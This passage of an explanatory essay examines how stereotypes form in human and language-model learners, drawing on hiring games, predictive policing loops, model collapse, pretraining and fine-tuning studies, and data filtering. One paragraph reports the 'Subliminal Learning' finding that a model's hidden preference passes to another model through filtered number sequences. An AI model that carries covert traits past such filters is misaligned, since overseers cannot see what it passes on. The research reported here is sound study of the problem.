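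Thompson sampling never completely stops choosing any group, so its estimates slowly improve. A simpler learner that always picks the group with the highest estimate may never correct itself. If the first group it asks helps 90% of the time, there is an 80% chance that helpful responses will always outnumber refusals. In that case, the group's estimate never falls back to 50%, so the learner never tries the other three groups and keeps a false association of about 40 percentage points however long it runs.

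### The same game with people

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths then turned the model into an online game. In the fictional "Toma City", players asked members of four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, to help with a small business, and earned a cent each time someone helped. After 40 rounds, players estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would help.

The first experiment had 399 players in eight conditions. In some conditions the groups differed, or players were told beforehand that one group was especially generous. The main comparison involved 100 people who were told nothing about the groups beforehand and faced four equally helpful ones. Of these people, 55 chose their own partners, and the program picked partners evenly for the other 45. The second experiment, with 2,005 people, added two conditions.

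| How players met the groups | Players | Best-rated | Second | Third | Worst-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chose partners | 55 | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Experiment 1: met partners at random | 45 | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |
| Experiment 2: chose partners | 502 | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Experiment 2: saw another player's choices and results | 500 | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Experiment 2: saw another player's choices, with results reordered | 501 | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
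| Experiment 2: met partners at random | 502 | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

In the first experiment, even the players who met partners at random gave estimates 17 points apart. They may have reported what they saw fairly accurately, because the researchers seem to have ranked the groups separately for each player, and ranking turns chance differences into a gap. If a player meets ten members of each group and every member helps 90% of the time, the most helpful group in that sample will on average have helped 98% of the time and the least helpful 80%.

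Choosing widened the gap by 27 points in the first experiment (44 against 17) but only 10 in the second (32 against 22). The second figure is more reliable because that experiment had about ten times as many players in each condition.

In the two added conditions, which psychologists call yoked, each player received a sequence from someone else's game. Players who saw both a chooser's choices and their results had no control, yet their estimates differed slightly more than the choosers' did. An unbalanced sample was therefore enough to produce the effect, without the experience of choosing.

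Reordering the results broke the link between a refusal and the switch to another group that often followed it. This weakened the effect, but about 70% of the extra spread in the yoked players' estimates remained, so most of it must have come from seeing some groups much less often than others. In the first experiment, choosers met their best-rated group 22 times on average and their worst-rated group five times. Applying the rule of succession to those numbers gives estimates of 87% and 79%, a much smaller gap than the one in people's estimates.

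### Avoidance after a bad encounter

People also avoid groups after bad experiences. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, Denrell (2005) argues that this makes negative first impressions last longer than positive ones. Someone with a mistakenly good impression of a person will meet that person again and find out the truth, while someone with a mistakenly bad impression will stay away.

For example, suppose half of all encounters with members of any group are pleasant, and people rate a group by its share of pleasant encounters. If everyone meets a group twice, its average rating will be 50%. If people meet a group a second time only when the first encounter was pleasant, half of them will stop at a rating of 0%, a quarter will reach 50% and a quarter 100%, which averages 37.5%.

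If people have to work with members of group A but can avoid group B, they will therefore rate B 12.5 points lower on average, even though the groups are the same. Unlike the preferences in Toma City, this false association is against the same group for everyone who can avoid B, so a whole population could come to share it. Frequent contact protects A because it gives people a chance to correct a bad first impression.

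The size of the gap depends on how much one bad encounter lowers people's estimates. Under the rule of succession, one unpleasant encounter gives an estimate of 33% rather than 0%, and the average ratings become 50% for A and 48% for B. Shrinkage, which created the false association in the 1976 data, nearly removes this one.

### Sorting groups into jobs

The first Toma City game involved only one kind of help, so a group could seem better or worse but not suited to a particular role. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) instead asked players to recommend people for 20 jobs. The jobs varied in how much warmth and competence they seemed to require, and every candidate had a 90% chance of success at each job.

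Their experiment, with 1,310 people, compared players who made the recommendations with others who watched the city's mayor choose at random. After a success, players who made the recommendations chose members of the same group for similar jobs. One who found that a Reku made a good custodian, for instance, then recommended Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers. Some players came to see one group as competent but cold and another as warm but incompetent, although individuals varied considerably.

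Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models almost the same task. In each of a game's 40 rounds, a model read a job title, chose among four candidates, one from each group, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. The model learned only from the growing record in its prompt. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model and instructions.

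They sorted the jobs into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors, and measured how strongly each group became concentrated in particular types. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's jobs that fall into each type, the group's score is

2 + (p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

with any term equal to zero when its share is zero. The stratification index is the average of these scores. It runs from 0, when every group's jobs divide evenly among the types, to 2, when each group does only one type of job. The table gives a group with ten jobs as an example.

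| How ten jobs divide among the four types | Score | Average result close to this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 | Random assignment, 0.25 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 | People, 0.84 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 | Frontier models, 1.39 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | |

Random assignment scores above zero because ten jobs rarely divide evenly by chance. The frontier models scored from 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 72B with step-by-step reasoning to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3. Models produced similar results when they assigned refugees to Canadian cities (1.13 on average) or conscripts to military camps (1.26), so the effect doesn't depend on the hiring scenario.

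A group with only one hire has all its jobs in one type, so neglecting a group can raise the index as much as typecasting it, unless the average gives little weight to groups with few hires. The index also measures the models' choices rather than their beliefs. As in the teammate experiment, a slight preference could lead a model to make very unequal choices.

### Different favourites in different runs

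Which group a model favoured for a job depended largely on luck. If a model hires a Tufa doctor at the start of two games, and the doctor succeeds in one but fails in the other, the model will tend to keep hiring Tufas as doctors in the first game and try other groups in the second. Later choices build on that early result. Wu and colleagues measured how much the same group's jobs differed between games. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, with higher numbers meaning less consistency.

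For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the labels White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and with jobs stereotypically associated with each group. The models again stratified strongly, but inconsistency fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models assigned the same groups to the same kinds of jobs in game after game, which suggests that these associations came from pretraining.

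The invented names weren't completely neutral either. The researchers asked each model to fill a single vacancy with no history, repeated this for a total of 400 hires, and calculated one index from all of them. The models' indices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. The researchers took this as evidence of no prior association because the indices were below the baseline of 0.25, but that baseline is for 40 hires, and 400 independent random assignments would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index in this test when it answered without reasoning, and it also had the most consistent favourites across games, at 0.30. Some of its stratification may reflect the names.

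If each employer's program starts from its own history, these biases will partly cancel across the economy, because one firm may favour a group that another overlooks. But if thousands of firms use a program with a shared memory, one unlucky start could disadvantage the same group at all of them. Communication can have a similar effect, as it did in the populations of agents that settled on a common letter.

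### Why newer models did worse

In every model family that Wu and colleagues compared, newer or larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification score was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered without reasoning. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the July 2026 version of the study extended the tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and still found the problem worse in more capable models. It also reported that models scored 65% higher than people.

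The researchers attribute this to better models drawing more precise conclusions from past outcomes. The older model's low score supports that explanation. It scored about 0.22, an eighth of Claude Sonnet 4's score, and random assignment would give the same result. A model that ignores outcomes can't form a stereotype from them, but it also can't learn which candidates are good when there is a real difference.

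Newer models did better on BBQ, a standard test with questions about people from familiar social groups. Each question is independent of the others, so the test can't detect a bias that develops over 40 decisions. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the models were becoming fairer.

### Does it cost anything to stop exploring?

When every candidate has a 90% chance of success, any way of choosing leads to about 36 successes in 40 hires. A hirer who stays with the first successful group loses nothing, and doesn't have to believe that the other groups are worse. On this view, the learners in the experiments behaved sensibly, because exploration had no value there.

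This is a good defence of the hirer's choices, but not of the estimates made by players in Toma City who said that a group would help 42 times out of 100 when the true figure was 90. The groups that the hirer passes over also still lose out. But if satisfaction with early success were the whole explanation, stratification should disappear when success is rare, because the hirer would keep looking for something better.

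To test whether early success drives stratification, Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10% for every candidate. Stratification generally fell, so early success evidently explains much of it. But only two combinations, GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, scored below random assignment. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 without reasoning, compared with 0.31 with it. When the researchers replaced the uniform 10% with GPT-4o's own estimates of the share of people who could do each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

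The objection fails if the groups really differ, because a hirer who settles on one group too early can miss a better one. In another test, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Forty hires contain little information about differences this small, so that result is not as bad as it sounds. A hirer who tried every group equally often in every type of job, and then named the group with the best record, would be right about a third of the time. With 80 hires, the same strategy would be right about 39% of the time, but the models stayed at 26.2%. Their failure to improve with more hires is better evidence that they explored too little than their result after 40.

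### Getting a learner to explore

Bai and colleagues tested three remedies on 807 people: a bonus for diverse hires, a lower success rate, and travel restrictions that made two groups unavailable most of the time. All three led players to spread their hires more evenly and also weakened their stereotypes, though less reliably. Lowering the success rate reduced stereotypes about twice as much as either of the other changes, but employers could hardly use that remedy in practice.

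The simplest remedies did little to reduce stratification in language models. Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced it slightly, but often by too little to be statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference for three of the four models tested, and left Qwen's stratification at 0.91. A model that strongly prefers one candidate will usually still choose it at a higher temperature.

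Asking models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped. A bonus for varied hiring helped much more. The first time a model hired from a group for a given type of job, it earned an extra point, the same as for a successful hire. It earned half a point for the second such hire, a third of a point for the third, and so on. With this bonus, nearly all the models scored below random assignment, with Gemini the main exception.

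Models that get a bonus for spreading jobs around can be expected to do so. The result shows that the models could follow a different objective, but not whether their assessments of the groups changed. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires when each group really was suited to a different type of job. An employer would need to know whether the groups differed before deciding how large to make the bonus, but the exploration was supposed to reveal that.

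Giving the models more information about candidates also lowered the index. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education lowered it by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. But the researchers assigned these details at random, and success does not appear to have depended on them. The models may have replaced some of their false associations about ethnicity with false associations about age or education, which the index would not measure.

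### Police who find crime where they look

A hiring program learns the success rate of only the people it picks. The problem is worse in systems that keep a count instead of a rate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses a program that sends police to places with more recorded crime. Police find more crime where they patrol, so the program's decisions affect the records it uses.

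A simplified version of their model has two neighbourhoods, A and B, with the same crime rate and one recorded crime each. The program sends each patrol to A with a probability equal to A's share of recorded crime. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add it to the record. After a first discovery in A, the record contains two crimes for A and one for B, so the next patrol has a two-thirds chance of going to A.

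Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. A's share of the record eventually settles at a value between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. In half of cases, one neighbourhood ends up with more than three-quarters of the recorded crime. Later data can't correct this, because the police use the existing record to decide where to collect them. Starting with more crimes in the record makes an extreme result less likely.

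If one neighbourhood instead has slightly more crime, its share of the record gradually approaches 100%, and the program eventually sends nearly every patrol there. This is an extreme form of bias amplification, since a true difference of a few per cent becomes an almost total one.

Ensign and colleagues propose adding a smaller share of the crimes police find to the record where patrols are more frequent. If 80% of patrols go to A, the police would add 20% of the crimes they find there and 80% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, the two neighbourhoods then contribute equally to the new records (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), and A's share moves back towards one half. Crimes that residents report independently also weaken the loop, but do not remove it.

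Dividing the number of crimes found by the number of patrols would also show that the neighbourhoods are alike. The program makes the same error as someone who compares only the numbers of bad acts in the 1976 table, but in policing the error also determines where the next data come from.

### Learners taught by earlier learners

People get many of their beliefs about groups from other people. Martin and colleagues (2014) studied this with chains of participants in *The Spontaneous Formation of Stereotypes via Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. The first person in a chain learned about imaginary aliens whose personality traits the researchers had assigned at random, and each later person learned from the previous person's answers. The random associations gradually turned into simpler rules linking traits to categories of alien. Later participants found the information easier to learn and could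 use it to make guesses about aliens they had never seen.

A simple calculation shows how such a chain can magnify a slight bias. Suppose the first learner sees the acts from the 1976 study and applies the rule of succession. It then makes up 26 acts for A and 13 for B in proportion to its estimates, and the next learner sees only those. The table gives the average estimates after different numbers of learners.

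| Learners in the chain | Share of A's acts judged good | Share of B's acts judged good | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 63.3% | 59.4% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 59.2% | 54.6% | 4.6 |
| 20 | 54.4% | 51.1% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 50.5% | 50.0% | 0.5 |

The gap between the estimates nearly quadruples and then closes. Each learner shrinks the estimates further towards one half, and B's estimate moves faster. By the end, the original acts have almost no influence. If the learners had started with a different value for each group, the chain would have ended at that difference. A long chain can therefore reveal an inductive bias that is hard to detect in one learner.

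Language models also change the texts they pass on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had models repeatedly rewrite each other's texts and measured qualities such as toxicity and positivity. The texts tended to drift towards particular levels of these qualities, especially when the instructions gave the models more freedom. The experiment did not test whether traits became associated with social groups.

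A similar chain forms when developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024) that rare material disappears first. One reason is chance. If a type of description makes up one in 1,000 documents, a sample of 1,000 documents will miss it 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot restore it.

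Chance can also separate two groups whose original descriptions were equally favourable. Suppose half the descriptions of each group are favourable at the start, and every model copies the proportions in its data exactly. Each model learns from only 1,000 descriptions of A and 50 of B, all written by the previous model. After 20 models, the favourable share will typically be about 7 points away from one half for A and about 29 points away for B, in either direction. The smaller group can therefore end up with mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable descriptions, even though no model adds a bias of its own.

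The outcome is much better if developers keep the original data. If each model's 50 descriptions of B are added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, B is typically about 5 points from one half after 20 models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported a comparable benefit in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where models stopped deteriorating once the researchers added generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. Developers usually mix the two, so the worst forecasts of collapse are based on a practice that few would follow.

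Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline over successive generations of models, even when the first data set was unbiased.

Generated data can also carry a preference that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and Cloud and colleagues removed any that referred to the preference. A second model trained on the remaining sequences became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. This generally happened only when both models had started from the same weights, which suggests that the numbers carried traces specific to the first model rather than a hidden message about owls.

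## How much of the bias in real language models comes from their data?

A language model that faithfully copied its training text would be biased, because people wrote most of the text. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed how much of this bias word embeddings pick up. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, using similarities between embeddings in place of people's reaction times. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced the biases that the test finds in people. Across 50 occupations, an occupation's closeness to female words also had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of its workers who were women. Word frequency distorts such scores, as the shuffled copies of Wikipedia showed, but it is unlikely to produce such a close match with employment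 figures.

Language models' biases are similarly linked to their training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They gave the models pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights, this rate rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. The model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly if the stereotype's words occurred together more often in the training text, even after the researchers allowed for how common each word was. This link was absent at the start of training and statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards.

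In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly models and human text favor "we" over "they". They had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In four large collections of web text, the figures were 68% and 69%. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average. The higher pooled figures could mean that models exaggerate this bias slightly, but many of the models had learned from other mixtures of text.

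### Changing the text

A correlation between text and model doesn't prove that the text caused the bias. The Pythia models allow a better test, because their developers published the training text and the order in which it was used. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) reran the end of pretraining from a saved checkpoint, with masculine pronouns in the text replaced by feminine ones. They did this for the last 7% of the text with models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and for the last 21% with one model.

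The models became less biased on both tests. On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model matches to an occupation, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The models' general ability to predict text hardly declined. Since the rest of the training was the same, the pronouns must have caused the change in bias.

The experiment shows that text can alter a bias, but not that text is its only source. The new text no longer linked men and women with different occupations, but it also made feminine pronouns far more common. A model that only learned to predict "she" more often everywhere would look less stereotyped about carpenters and more stereotyped about nurses, so its overall score would depend on the mix of questions.

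Hu and colleagues changed the text used in fine-tuning instead. Training on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats made models much more hostile to "them". The odds of a negative sentence had been 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are", and fine-tuning raised this to 550%. When the researchers removed both the positive "We are" sentences and the negative "They are" sentences from the tweets, a small GPT-2 model was about as biased after fine-tuning as before, or less so. This is strong evidence that those sentences contributed to the bias, at least for a small model and a bias that is easy to recognise in the text.

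### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied which stage of training shapes a model's biases. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on both models' instruction data, three times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its examples. They measured 32 biases in judgement and decision-making, including stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group.

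Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Even 0.10 is low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and only a small part of one data set, which may have limited the effect of fine-tuning. However, they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had fully fine-tuned.

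This result traces the bias to pretraining but doesn't show that the pretraining text caused it. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text. If OLMo's design made it prone to some bias, that bias would survive a change of fine-tuning data, just as a bias learned from text would.

Fine-tuning can still change which people a model writes about. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the gendered words used with 220 occupations in the pretraining text of an early OLMo model and in more than three million of its outputs. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. On average, the more common gender accounted for about 75% of the gendered words in the text and 85% in the output of the pretrained model.

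Some of that increase may come from how the researchers counted. In the training text, they counted every gendered word in a sentence that mentioned the occupation, including words about other people. In the output, they discarded any text that contained both male and female words. Both choices would make the model look more extreme than its data.

After fine-tuning, the same model wrote about women in most occupations, although 61% of the gendered words in its first set of fine-tuning data were male. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3. They asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying gender. Each stage of fine-tuning raised the odds that it would write about a woman. By the end, those odds were 3.14 times what they had been after pretraining,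 an increase that would turn a 50% chance into 76%. The fine-tuning text contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and its mentions of these occupations were mostly male.

The fine-tuning data's gender counts therefore don't explain the shift, but the learner may not have created it either. Part of the difference may come from the change of prompt, because the pretrained model had to continue a first-person description while the fine-tuned versions were instructed to write a story. Among the fine-tuned versions, which all had the same prompt, the odds rose only from 2.31 to 3.14 times the original, with wide margins of error.

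Fine-tuning on preferences can also push a model in a direction that a simple word count would not predict. In the preference data that Thaler and colleagues examined, both the accepted and the rejected answers contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was larger in the rejected ones. A model that learns from the difference between them can learn to write about women more often. Fine-tuning raised the number of women in the OLMo 3 stories without removing the stereotypes. Carpenters were still among the least likely to be women, and secretaries among the most likely.

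Yahia and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning left the overall strength of stereotypes much the same. They added noise to a model's internal representation of the word for a social group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. When they then restored the original activity one point at a time, the preference returned at nearly the same points before and after fine-tuning. Activity copied from the pretrained model into its fine-tuned version, or the reverse, restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly kept what the models had learned in pretraining, although the three models tested this way had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

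### Tracing a bias to documents

Data attribution tries to identify the training documents responsible for a particular output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that creates two versions of a trained model, one adjusted to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. The method then compares how well the two versions predict each training document. If the difference is large, the document probably influenced the output.

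Checking such an estimate means retraining the model without the document, which takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time for its checks. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

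Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A method can estimate how much a document matters on average if the text is reshuffled and the model retrained, or how much it mattered in the one training run that actually took place. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains that text a model reads late in training has more influence on it. A document that the model happened to read last may therefore matter a lot in that run but little on average.

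Even a perfect attribution method couldn't separate the data's contribution from the learner's. For the 1976 acts, the rule of succession gives estimates of 19/28 for A and 10/15 for B. Removing one of A's good acts lowers A's estimate to 18/27, which equals B's. An attribution method would therefore correctly attribute the whole gap to that act. But the acts contain no association, and the gap exists only because of how the learner treats small samples.

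### Same text, different seeds

If the text alone determined a model's biases, models trained on the same text with different seeds should have the same biases. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made this testable in *PolyPythias* by training Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Yahia and colleagues compared the ten models with 410 million weights. Overall scores on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs, differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but scores on the pairs about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44 points.

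The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 72 of the pairs concern appearance. If ten models all had the same 65% chance of choosing the stereotype on each pair, their scores would typically spread over about 17 percentage points by luck. Van der Wal and colleagues also attribute the large differences between seeds to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

The evidence of real differences is better for older models. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), researchers pretrained BERT with several seeds and used each version to build programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They scored how closely the programs' errors followed occupational gender stereotypes. The scores averaged 0.45 and varied between seeds about twice as much as they would have if the pretraining seed had made no difference. After the researchers trained 25 more programs on several of the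 versions, two seeds still differed by 0.20, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) also reports that BERT's gender scores for professions were only weakly correlated between seeds.

The choice of seed thus affects how strong some stereotypes become. However, a difference between seeds need not mean that a model has learned a false association, because each seed may lead a model to exaggerate some of the associations in its text and understate others. Comparing seeds also can't reveal a bias that every run shares.

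Changing the text doesn't always make much more difference than changing the seed. Yahia and colleagues compared five billion-weight models trained on different mixtures of two large collections. Their scores on another stereotype test, StereoSet, ranged from 60.97% to 63.49%, a spread of about 2.5 points, and the highest came from a mixture rather than from either collection alone. In the smaller models, scores on this test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points between seeds. If the same were true of the larger ones, five models trained on identical text would typically span about two points. Both collections consist largely of web text, so we can learn little from this comparison about how models would score if their training text contained no stereotypes.

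### Biases that appear during training

Pythia models are trained on shuffled text, so the content is roughly the same throughout training. If a bias suddenly appears or grows, the learning process must explain the timing. In all the models that van der Wal and colleagues trained, a strong preference for male words appeared between steps 100 and 1,000. Other research has found that language models learn how common each word is before they learn how words depend on context. A model at the earlier stage would favour "he" after every occupation because "he" is more common, so this skew would not be an association between gender and occupation.

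*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found a much later change in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. The researchers tested whether the model could tell if a worker in a short text was male, female or of unspecified gender. After about 80,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it became better and more confident at answering "male" than "female". On their measure, the gap between the two grew from 0.05 at that point to 0.73 at the end of training. Stopping at 80,000 steps would have made the model 92.5% fairer by this measure, but reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 1.7%.

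The change looks sudden on this measure, but it was undetectable on the simpler score that Biderman and colleagues used for WinoBias. Patel and colleagues studied only one training run of this model, and another seed might have produced a different curve. Their result shows that a model can become more biased while training on much the same text. It doesn't show that the model went beyond the associations in that text, because it may have been learning them more completely.

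The same problem arises when bias grows with model size. When the text didn't specify a worker's gender, the model with 6.9 billion weights assigned one more often than the model with 160 million did, and most often it assigned "male". A larger model could be adding a bias or could be better at learning one that its training text contains. Whether bias grows with size also depends on the test. In Biderman and colleagues' results, larger models were more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs but less so on WinoBias.

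### Differences that people do not show

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) looked for stereotypes where text offers little guidance. They showed people inkblots and abstract art and asked them what they saw. They asked other people to predict what members of a group, such as Republicans or women, would see. GPT-4o mini and a Llama model did both tasks, answering the first as a member of a group. The researchers then used a language model to classify the answers as belonging to one of two groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy with GPT-4o mini as the classifier.

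| | Republicans and Democrats | Women and men | Extroverts and introverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People describing what they saw | 49% | 54% | 60% |
| People predicting what a group would see | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini playing a member of the group | 51% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini predicting what a group would see | 90% | 85% | 99.9% |

People in different groups saw much the same things, but the model predicted sharp differences, even after the researchers fine-tuned it on real participants' answers. The researchers call this "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences matched neither people's answers nor the model's own answers in the first task.

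These are false associations about what people see, but the training text may still be their source. People also predicted differences that did not exist, and the web contains many claims about how Republicans and Democrats think. A model could apply those claims to an inkblot it has never seen. The percentages exaggerate the strength of the model's associations. Its answers varied much less than people's, which makes even a small difference between groups easy to detect. A model also did the sorting, and it may have the same stereotypes it was used to detect.

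### Models that pass one test and fail another

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* raises a similar question about models that developers have trained to avoid stereotypes. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions by saying that it lacked enough information. They then asked eight models to write one of two group labels next to each word in a list. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Across the models, they found stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics. The models also made biased decisions, such as suggesting that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings, though these biases were weaker.

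The experiment didn't test where these associations came from, although the word "form" in the title could suggest that the models invented them. The simplest explanation is that the models learned them from pretraining text, and fine-tuning taught the models how to answer questions that are obviously about prejudice. Choosing one label per word can also turn a slight preference into a unanimous result, like any other conversion of probabilities into decisions. Some of the words came from classic psychology experiments, so a model might also have been repeating a published result. And "black" has unpleasant meanings in English that have nothing to do with race. A researcher would need the training text to separate these explanations, and OpenAI has not published it for GPT-4.

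### What would separate the two sources

One approach is to train models with different seeds, sizes and designs on the same text, then compare the association in each model with the association in the text. Any difference between the models must come from the learner, but a bias they all share could come from the data or the learner.

To find a shared bias, the researcher has to keep the learner fixed and remove the association from the text. One way to remove it is to swap the names and pronouns of two groups in a random half of the documents, which leaves the sentences readable. This is better than shuffling every word, because a language model can't learn a language from shuffled words. If models trained on the edited text still favour the same group across many seeds, either the learner is responsible or the editing missed some clues.

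Even this experiment would not always give a single figure for the data's share of the bias. Suppose the text links an occupation with men by 20 percentage points, a model trained on it does so by 30, and a model trained on the edited text shows no link. Removing the association from the text eliminates all 30 points, so one could say that the data caused all of the bias. But a model that reproduced the text's association exactly would have shown only 20 points, so one could also say that the learner added a third of the bias. Both statements are correct, because the learner amplified an association that the text supplied. If the model trained on the edited text still showed five points, and the editing had missed nothing, those five points would come from the learner alone.

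Invented groups avoid the problem of missed clues, because no earlier text describes them. Researchers have put such groups into prompts, as in the hiring game, but the models had already learned from ordinary text how to judge a group from a few examples.

| Test | Largest version described so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different seeds | Ten language models at each of five sizes, up to 410 million weights | Similar overall scores, with larger differences on some topics |
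| Same text, different sizes | Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion weights | Bias grows on some tests and shrinks on others |
| Same learner, edited text | Pronouns changed in the last 7% of pretraining, up to 6.9 billion weights | Less bias, and a reversal on one test |
| Same learner, shuffled text | Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia | Gender scores without any association in the text |
| Invented groups in a prompt | Commercial language models | Preferences between equally good groups |

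None of these studies trained a large language model from scratch on text without a given association, or added invented groups to its pretraining text. Adding invented groups would be much cheaper, because a developer could mix the new documents into text it already planned to use. The documents could describe two invented peoples who behave equally well, with twice as many documents about one as about the other. A second training run with the names swapped would show whether any preference depended on the number of documents or the sound of the name.

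## What can filtering or balancing the training data achieve?

If much of a model's bias comes from its training data, changing the data should reduce it. Developers can filter the data by removing selected documents before training, or balance it by changing the number of examples from each group and with each label. Most large experiments on language models have tested filtering, usually to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and it does this well.

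### Removing a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their stronger filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared about half of them. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

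The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On general tests they did about as well as the unfiltered model. They also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt, and they did well when it included a passage containing the answer.

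Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words. Deleting words reduced medical knowledge just as much and did less damage to knowledge of related biology. Both methods became more effective as models grew. After word deletion, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about a thirtieth after document deletion.

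### Why a stereotype is harder to remove than a fact

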